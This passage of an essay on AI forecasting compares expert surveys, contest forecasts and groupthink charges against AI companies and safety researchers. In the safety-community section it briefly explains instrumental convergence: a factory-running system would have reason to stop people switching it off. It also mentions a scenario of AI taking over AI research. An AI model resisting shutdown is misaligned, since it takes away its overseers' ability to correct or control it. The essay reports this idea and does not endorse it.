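The 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), with an even chance reached in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another. The forecast is also for when the panel will agree that a system meets the definition, which could be some years after one first does if panellists disagree.

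LEAP's organisers had already misdescribed the answers to a question of this kind. *Introducing LEAP*, their announcement, stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and compress years of research into days. A reader who checked the full report pointed out in the comments that panellists had predicted what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not how likely each scenario was. The organisers corrected the description in 2025.

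Two experts can both answer 23% and hold very different beliefs about rapid progress. One is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to exaggerate it and call it rapid. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid. An average of such answers can't be converted into a probability unless we know how much agreement the experts expected. The 2026 question about AGI avoids this problem because it asks for the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, that a majority will agree.

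### Whether scaling is enough, and whether to slow down

The answers come close to a consensus on one question about methods. The AAAI (2025) asked 24 experienced researchers to write a report on 17 topics in AI research, and surveyed the wider community to accompany it. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

This result is surprising because critics often accuse the field of blind faith in scaling. But researchers' work is a poor guide to their beliefs, as Kitcher's example showed. Someone may train larger language models all year mainly because those projects get published.

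There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the 76% figure. The respondents were volunteers, about two-thirds of them from universities and just over half from Europe, so researchers at the companies that build the largest models had little weight. Those researchers know more about what scaling has achieved, but they also have a stronger motive to believe in it. Many AAAI members work on logic, planning and other methods that compete with neural networks. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when companies were starting to train language models to reason at length, so some respondents may have taken "current approaches" to mean only larger models trained on more text. By then, most company researchers had also stopped regarding that as sufficient.

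The answer also doesn't show when respondents expect AGI. The 76% would include both someone who thinks AGI needs one more big idea, which a laboratory will find in 2028, and someone who thinks it needs ten and will take until 2200.

Researchers' views on how fast AI should advance are harder to summarise. In the November 2026 survey, a majority favoured slowing or stopping advanced AI, which Sandle took as a sign that unease about the pace had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. But "slowing or stopping" covers both wanting an extra month of testing before each release and wanting governments to close the laboratories. People who hold these two positions might well vote differently on an actual policy.

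Earlier surveys found less support for restraint, though their questions differed. About 70% of respondents to the AAAI survey opposed halting research towards AGI until there was a way to fully control such systems. In the UCL survey, which Tech Brew (2025) covered, four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible, 29% were in favour, and the rest took neither side. In the same survey, 51% regarded AGI as inevitable.

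These figures suggest that opinion moved towards caution between 2024 and 2026, which would be understandable after such fast progress, but they cannot establish it because the surveys asked different questions. A person could consistently oppose a complete halt, oppose maximum speed and favour slowing down, and so give the apparently cautious answer in two surveys and the apparently bold one in the other. Measuring the change would require asking comparable samples the same question, in the same words, in different years.

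A view about what should happen also differs from a forecast. Machine-learning researchers know more than most people about how these systems fail, which makes their concern worth hearing. But whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm depends on values, economics and what other countries would do, and a majority of AI researchers has no special authority on those subjects.

### What researchers think their colleagues believe

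Researchers usually judge what their field thinks from conference talks, social media and conversations at lunch rather than surveys, and some people talk much more than others in these settings. The UCL team argued that the range of views among AI researchers was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people". If so, the field may be in a state of pluralistic ignorance, in which researchers keep quiet about doubts that most of their colleagues share.

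In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 researchers who work on language. They asked respondents whether they agreed with a list of controversial statements and to guess how many others would agree. One statement was that scaling up existing techniques, with resources that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, but only 17% did.

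That gap of 30 percentage points was among the largest in the survey. Researchers also overestimated how much their colleagues valued benchmarks, and underestimated how many thought progress would need ideas from linguistics or assumptions about language that experts build into a system. In each case, they believed the field was more committed to scaling and benchmark scores than it was.

People who are unsure may guess near 50%, which would lead them to overestimate agreement with views that few people hold. This could explain part of the result on scaling, but not the results on linguistics. Respondents split almost evenly on whether linguistic structure and built-in assumptions were necessary, so guesses of 50% would have been nearly right, yet the average guess was too low.

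The sample may also have been unrepresentative. Michael and colleagues reached only about 5% of the active researchers they were aiming for. Perhaps believers in scaling were busy training models and ignored the survey, so the guesses about the field could have been correct and the 17% wrong. But uneven response would explain the whole gap only if believers were about a quarter as likely to respond as everyone else, since the odds of agreement are 0.89 to 1 at 47% and 0.20 to 1 at 17%. Grace and colleagues found much smaller differences in response between groups in 2023, including between industry and other researchers, so uneven response probably explains some of the gap but not most of it.

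The result is therefore good evidence that language researchers misjudged one another's views in 2022, but weaker evidence that this led anyone to stay silent. Michael and colleagues did not measure whether people who overestimated support for scaling were more likely to hide their doubts or drop other projects. The average guess for the share of scaling enthusiasts was also just below half, nearly three times the actual share, so the typical respondent did not think they were a majority.

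ChatGPT appeared a few months after the survey, and researchers' opinions may have changed a great deal since. The majority's doubts about scaling also look less likely to be right now. Respondents could have badly misjudged what their colleagues believed, and those beliefs about the technology could also have been wrong.

In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does research on AI safety, surveyed more than 100 researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. This community is small, and many of its members read the same websites. AE Studio asked respondents for their own views and for a prediction of everyone else's, and it too found mismatches between the predictions and the actual answers. Respondents largely agreed on one central question, with few thinking that current research was on track to solve alignment before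 AGI arrives. The sample was small and consisted of volunteers, so the survey supports only the modest conclusion that even people who discuss a subject constantly can misread one another's views.

Misjudgements like these make it risky to ask one expert what the field thinks. A journalist who rang a well-informed language researcher in 2022 would probably have heard that about half the field believed in scaling. Asking even twenty researchers for their own opinions would have produced a better estimate. The same problem affects LEAP's question about progress by 2030, because a panellist with excellent judgement about AI can still predict badly how other panellists will describe its progress.

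Researchers rely on such impressions too, which can contribute to an information cascade. A doctoral student who thinks half the field expects scaling to solve everything has some reason to give up on a different idea, but less reason after learning that the true figure was 17%. Publishing what people privately believe costs very little compared with training a model, and it could keep some researchers from abandoning such ideas.

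## How past forecasts by AI experts have turned out

People have been predicting the progress of AI since the 1950s, and enough of the dates they predicted have passed to check how accurate they were. Dates are easier to judge than probabilities. If someone gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been reasonable.

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives AI an 80% chance of beating the best poker players by a certain date, a 30% chance of folding laundry well and a 10% chance of winning a mathematics contest. By that date AI has won at poker and mathematics but still can't fold laundry well. The squared differences are 0.04, 0.09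 and 0.81, so the Brier score is 0.31. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The forecaster was on the right side of 50% on two of the three questions but still did worse than this, because squaring heavily penalizes a confident mistake.

### The early optimists

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he expected such a machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

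Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but found that people often exaggerate how much hype there was. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work humans can do. People usually quote this without the surrounding passage, in which Simon expected humans to keep an economic advantage in rough physical work and in jobs that involve dealing with people face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains at least one careless error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

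A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what the field believed. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. The famous optimists were therefore in the minority, but a majority expected such machines by 2022, which was too early. The survey apparently did not ask how confident people were, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

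In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The experts' dates were similar to everyone else's, and more than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. Collections like this contain less independent evidence than you would expect from their size. In one that Muehlhauser examined, about 70% of the forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people interviewed by the same person in 2011 and 2012.

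After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a possibility within a few decades, partly because earlier failures had made them cautious. Most of the large forecasting errors since then have underestimated progress.

### The milestones of 2016

The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as transcribing speech as well as a person or beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds. Levermore (2023) checked the median answers six and a half years later. The researchers had expected about nine of the milestones by then, and Levermore judged that ten had happened. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21. It would have been 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner.

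The experts were much better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. Someone who expected nine milestones but had no idea which, and so gave each of the 32 a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost the same as the experts. Levermore rates the experts more favorably because randomly shuffling their forecasts among the milestones gave a worse score of 0.31. But that is an easy baseline to beat, since shuffling attaches confident forecasts to the wrong milestones. Levermore's rounding made the experts' score slightly worse than it should have been.

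The essayist Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same forecasts and was impressed. Six were too early and six too late, and only one outcome, AI's continued failure to win at Angry Birds, fell outside the researchers' 90% range. In the 2022 survey, which repeated the questions in the same words, he found that nine milestones had come earlier than the median forecast and none later. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10% chance of such an early date.

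Some of those milestones had already happened. A program called Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but in 2022 the median researcher expected this to happen in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that the question meant something harder, because nobody would ask about something AI had already done. That would not explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey, which they had put between four and ten years away.

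Alexander suspects that people answer such questions with a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the task. They might say in 2016 that a hard but possible task is "about six years away", and say the same in 2022. If AI manages the task in 2023, the first forecast looks very accurate and the second looks far off, though both came from the same reasoning. The data partly fit this explanation. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if everyone had repeated the same number, and not at all if they had kept to the same date.

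The poker answer also gives some reason to doubt that AI researchers reliably know even what present systems can do. They know the systems they work with, but someone who designs vision software may know no more than a journalist about the state of computer poker.

The 2016 survey looked more accurate when it was scored in 2023 than it would today. A check in 2023 could show that a milestone was overdue, but not that a later one would arrive decades early. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to prove new theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and those surveyed in 2022 expected it in 2037. AI was proving such theorems by 2026. The milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems, which is harder to judge, but on the proofs alone the 2016 forecast was about 40 years too late.

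### Contests with money at stake

Forecasting contests pay for accuracy, whereas people who answer a survey by email lose nothing by being careless. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues offered prizes for predicting the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June 2022. The entrants were mostly practised forecasters with no special knowledge of AI.

One of the benchmarks was MATH, a set of competition-style problems on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside their 90% ranges. Video recognition improved slightly faster than they expected. Progress was slower than they expected on the remaining benchmark, which tested vision systems on images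 altered to fool them. They expected 70.4%, and the result was 66.6%.

The entrants may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question. However, Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026. AI's score in 2022 was already near the 75th percentile of that forecast. Steinhardt thought most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse than the contestants, but no one had collected their predictions beforehand.

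Open Philanthropy (2023) found a similar pattern in a larger contest on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. Of the 111 questions, 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, but only because underestimates of benchmark scores offset overestimates of computing power and the number of research papers. Some of these questions were poor measures of AI progress, such as a set about the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

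The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The tournament's 169 participants, who were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons, made predictions and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes.

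| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Brier scores for the Olympiad are 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters. These look similar even though the experts thought gold nearly four times as likely as the superforecasters did. The Brier score hardly distinguishes between very low probabilities, and the ratio would have mattered more to anyone deciding whether to prepare for the event.

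The experts' advantage was limited to these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups performed equally well overall. Both did far better than a comparison group of educated members of the public.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to predict the coming year, and 421 did. They were not a representative sample of the field. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Almost three quarters had worked on or studied AI, though most of those had five years of experience or less.

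Forecasters predicted AI benchmark scores well, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, their median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a test of open-ended machine-learning problems. They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults (88% forecast, 80.9% actual), and too low on tests of using ordinary computer programs (60% forecast, 72.6% actual) and cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual).

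Their forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were worse. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed growth of only up to threefold, when revenue grew almost fivefold. Even from the correct starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

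AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel underestimated progress on benchmarks by much more. In late 2025, they forecast the best AI score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports median forecasts of 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025. The scores are coarse because the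 set contained only 15 problems, but 33% still meant solving five of them, while the median forecast for the end of 2026 was about two.

Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most of the panel predicted. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest respondents had made a far better forecast about half a year earlier, so the necessary information was available to anyone who followed the subject. Many of the economists and policy experts on the panel probably did not follow it.

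In spring 2026 the panel forecast time horizons, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes 80% of the time. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model, about double the earlier record. The median expert forecast had implied that a doubling would take about seven months.

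The final figure for 2026 may be hard to establish. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

The largest error was about mathematics. In the December 2024 survey presented in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem was about 2054. It happened 28 years earlier. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. He had expected a gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict such progress. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". The panel's median forecast of a 60% chance by 2040, on its easier question,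 looks reasonable in comparison.

In October 2026 Todd compared how well different groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were usually slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take between six and 18 months.

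This ranking may be weaker evidence of skill than it seems. AI progress sped up during those 18 months, so the groups that habitually expect the most progress were bound to look best. If progress had stalled in 2025, the same forecasts would have produced the reverse ranking.

### Forecasts that expected too much

A well-known recent example of over-optimism came from a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who already worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The programmers listed 246 tasks they already planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

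*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) compares predictions about existing AI tools with their measured effect on programmers' work. Machine-learning experts expected the tools to cut the time per task by 38%, economists expected 39%, and the programmers, who used the tools every day, expected 24%. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Even after finishing, the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

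METR (2025) was more confident that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up than that AI slows programmers down. Its next experiment supports that caution about the slowdown. Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) studied 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the original trial, with newer tools. Those ten took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect.

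The true benefit was probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI tended to drop out. Some programmers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers admitted to holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

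Surveys avoid this problem, but they rely on people's own estimates, which the first trial showed can be wrong. METR (2026) surveyed people about how much speed and value they gain from AI, and warns that respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately.

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. The estimate covers a company's whole research effort, so it can't be compared directly with the time a programmer takes to fix a bug. Outsiders also can't fully check it because, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Still, the experts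 who expected AI to speed up programming in early 2025 may have been wrong mainly about the timing.

"AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025, also predicted faster progress than occurred. It describes AI taking over AI research and surpassing people within about three years, and it includes many figures that readers can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), two of the scenario's creators, Lifland and Kokotajlo, estimated that progress during 2025 had been about 65% as fast as they had predicted. They raised the figure to about 75% after seeing data up to July 2026.

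The overall figure combines predictions that fared very differently. The scenario expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 and the best was 74.5%, but OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded its prediction. The figure also depends on the averaging method. Averaging all the predictions directly, instead of averaging by category first, would have given 75% from the start. Lifland and Kokotajlo were also grading their own work, though they published the calculations.

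By November the comparison had changed direction on one important measure. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate to calculate that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which put events five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this had been below 4% under even the most aggressive version of their own model. Forecasters known for overestimating the pace of AI progress had greatly underestimated it on this measure.

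Forecasters in the persuasion tournament also made errors on questions unrelated to AI. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, one-sixtieth of what the experts had forecast.

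Famous people's predictions about AI also tend to be too early. By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts and marked four of those as missed. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's view that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, which are unlikely to be the most careful.

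| Year made | Forecast | Who made it | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Computer chess champion by 1967 | Herbert Simon | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| 2016 | About 9 of 32 milestones by early 2023 | AI researchers | 10 | 1 too few |
| 2016 | Proofs worthy of top mathematics journals by 2066 | AI researchers | By 2026 | About 40 years too late |
| 2021 | 12.7% on MATH by mid-2022 | Contest forecasters | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
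| 2022 | 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 | AI experts | Happened | Brier score 0.84 |
| 2022 | 2.3% chance of the same | Superforecasters | Happened | Brier score 0.95 |
| 2022 | Hydrogen at $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 | Climate experts | $7.50 | Price 53% too low |
| 2024 | 40% on FrontierMath by end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40.7% | Under 1 point too low |
| 2024 | AI revenue of $16 billion a year by end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | $30.4 billion | 47% too low |
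| 2024 | Major open mathematics problem solved in about 2054 | AI researchers | 2026 | 28 years too late |
| 2025 | AI cuts programmers' time by 38% | Machine-learning experts | Time rose 19% | 57 points, in the wrong direction |
| 2025 | Pace of progress in "AI 2027" | The scenario's creators | 65%, later 75%, of that pace | About a third to a half too fast |
| 2025 | 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro by end of 2026 | Expert panel | 53% by end of 2025 | At least 39 points too low |

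### Continuing the line

In the persuasion tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One predicted that nothing would change, and the other, trend extrapolation, continued the measured trend without any expert judgement. The typical superforecaster or expert beat neither. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy substantially, by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

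Many of the questions suited the simple rules because they concerned either unlikely events that did not happen, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, or quantities that change slowly. But predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks.

Extrapolation still seems to be good advice for forecasting AI, if only because people so often ignore the trend. Epoch AI read the explanations that some AI Digest respondents gave for their cybersecurity forecasts, which were 20 points too low. Several had based their forecasts on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing trend.

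But a forecaster who extends a trend has to choose which trend to extend. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or fall back to its earlier rate. His forecasts often ended up halfway between the two, but progress continued at the faster rate. A forecaster also has to decide whether growth is linear or exponential. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives 8% a year later, while doubling every six months gives 16%. Todd also mistakenly treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, when it was a doubling, just like a rise from 10% to 20%.

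Sometimes forecasters have no trend to extrapolate. In 2021 few models had attempted the MATH benchmark, and all of them had done badly. Before AI first solved a major open problem in mathematics, its record on such problems contained only failures, so extrapolating from that record would have led to a forecast that it would never solve one.

### Good forecasters and the distant future

The persuasion tournament was partly meant to find out whether people who forecast the near future accurately take a particular view of long-run dangers. So far they do not. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100 were all close to zero. People who feared AI most predicted the near future about as well as people who thought such fears absurd.

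The AI Digest survey found a similar result. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who helped write "AI 2027", and Ege Erdil, a founder of the company Mechanize, who expects the most advanced AI to take decades. Much of their disagreement is about how closely benchmarks track progress towards machines that can do everything people do, a question that no benchmark result will settle.

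This makes it harder to use recent history in arguments about risk. The fact that some sceptics underestimated AI's mathematical ability in 2026 does not settle whether they or the forecasters who got it right are correct about human extinction. There is also little evidence, since only a few of the tournament's 38 questions concerned AI. The next large group of questions comes due in 2030.

### Groupthink or a common surprise

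AI researchers, superforecasters and the public all underestimated how good AI would become at mathematics and programming. Because people outside the field made the same mistake, groupthink among researchers is a poor explanation for it.

The AI Impacts respondents answered individually by email, and many had never met. Superforecasters, who were outside the field, were less accurate than these respondents, which is evidence against the idea that pressure within the field kept the respondents' forecasts low. The AI Digest respondents, many of whom read the same newsletter and shared an unusual view of the future, made the most accurate forecasts on benchmarks, even though social influence may have contributed to their agreement.

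People also disagreed too much for one prevailing view to explain their errors. The machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and had them give ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. For the question about how AI would rank in programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no result could fall inside more than half of them. Many people were too sure of their forecasts, enthusiasts and sceptics equally.

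It is more plausible that forecasters were all surprised by the same thing, since they were watching the same public results and progress then accelerated. The surprises were also not independent of one another. The same few models did well on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons, so missing all three may be closer to one mistake than to three. For the same reason, the agreement of 1,580 researchers that mathematics was decades away was much weaker evidence than it seemed, as the earlier arithmetic on correlated errors would suggest.

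Forecasters have now underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026, though the first surprise should have taught them something. Participants in the persuasion tournament made their forecasts in the same months that the MATH score jumped to 50%, and they still gave too low a probability to the results that followed. They were hopeful about hydrogen, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Many people seem to have independently formed the habit of distrusting steep trends and assuming that whatever looks difficult is far off.

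Forecasters can unlearn such a habit if someone shows them their errors. Todd says his own forecasts improved after he corrected his two mistakes at the end of 2025. The panel's record is less encouraging. By April 2026 its members had already seen AI pass their forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, and a model came close to their median forecast for time horizons less than three weeks after they made it. That model was unusually strong for its date, which excuses some of the error. Later rounds should show whether the panel's members adjust.

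## Groupthink charges against AI companies, safety researchers and sceptics

People inside and outside AI research made similar forecasting errors, but rival groups accuse each other of groupthink. Critics claim that staff at AI companies believe in rapid progress because their careers depend on it, that safety researchers have talked one another into expecting catastrophe, and that sceptics are protecting reputations they built on doubt. Most of these charges are about selection, where a group attracts people who already agree with it, or incentives, where its members gain from a belief. Both can produce sincere agreement without anyone keeping quiet. Few of the charges allege suppressed doubts, which Janis's theory requires.

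### Staff of the leading AI companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement of what many of them take for granted. They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and that competition puts intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone.

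Hiring, share ownership and secrecy could all sustain such beliefs within a company. Someone who thinks language models are a dead end is unlikely to apply for a job training them. Many employees own shares that are worth more if investors expect fast progress. They also see confidential results that outsiders can't check, which makes it tempting to dismiss outsiders' doubts as ignorance.

OpenAI's treatment of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the creators of "AI 2027", fits part of the groupthink charge, since the company hired someone who already expected fast progress and then restricted what he published. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, OpenAI hired him about a year after he published a forecast of AI progress up to 2026 on his blog. He had promised a sequel, but OpenAI limited what he could speculate about in public, and the sequel appeared only after he left in 2024 and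 founded the AI Futures Project. However, this is one case, and a limit on publishing doesn't show that anyone inside the company was afraid to disagree.

Commercial interest alone does not easily explain *Pacing the Frontier*. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief executive and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Slower development would probably lower the value of many of their shares.

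The signers asked only for the means to carry out a slowdown, though, not for the slowdown itself. A slowdown that binds everybody would also hurt each company less than stopping alone. Some critics think the companies would even gain from it. cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute over slowing AI, describes their suspicion that large laboratories want a "regulatory moat", meaning rules that are too expensive for small competitors to follow.

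This suspicion may be right about particular rules, but some versions of it can't be tested. *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), accuses Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI of describing AI as a messiah to investors and as Lucifer to Congress. If an executive's promises are taken as a way to raise money and their warnings as a way to win protection, nothing they say could count against the charge.

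Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than statements. cnBeta reports that Anthropic offered to let outside evaluators monitor its training and safety work over the long term, with almost the same access as employees. That is a real sacrifice for a secretive company, although Anthropic still removed much of the evidence from METR's published assessment in October.

As with other open letters, the signatures are weak evidence of what people privately think. Amodei signed, so an Anthropic employee could have signed out of agreement with the statement or to please the boss. But John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed to create common knowledge that the industry might need to coordinate, which is almost the opposite of groupthink. Such a list can counter pluralistic ignorance by showing employees who worry alone that people at rival companies worry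 too.

Company staff can reply that they see new results first, and that their leaders' recent forecasts have been more accurate than most people's, though slightly too optimistic. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote beside her signature that the speed of progress had repeatedly surprised her, even as she kept updating her predictions. If employees were only repeating a shared exaggeration, the results should have fallen short of their expectations.

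### The safety and forecasting community

People who work on catastrophic risks from AI mostly believe that systems far more capable than humans could arrive within years and that nobody yet knows how to control them reliably. Many also think they can learn something about such systems by reasoning, before the systems exist. One of their main ideas is instrumental convergence, the tendency of a capable system to pursue certain subgoals whatever its final goal is. For example, a system whose goal is to run a factory has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't run the factory if it is off.

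The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* questioned people attending a small, invitation-only summit run by the Centre for Effective Altruism in February 2026. The Centre is part of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median chance of 25%, and a mean of 34%, that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

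The range of answers is more revealing than the medians. Among the 59 people, the lowest estimate of the risk was 5% and the latest date for AGI was 2045, two years before the 2023 AI Impacts survey's date for HLMI. That survey was older and used a stricter definition, but the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median was still 2050 in spring 2026.

Selection explains much of this, as the organisers acknowledged. People who think AGI is a century away rarely make a career of preventing its dangers. One reader pointed out that people who worry mainly about the harms of present systems tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would probably not attend a summit on existential security.

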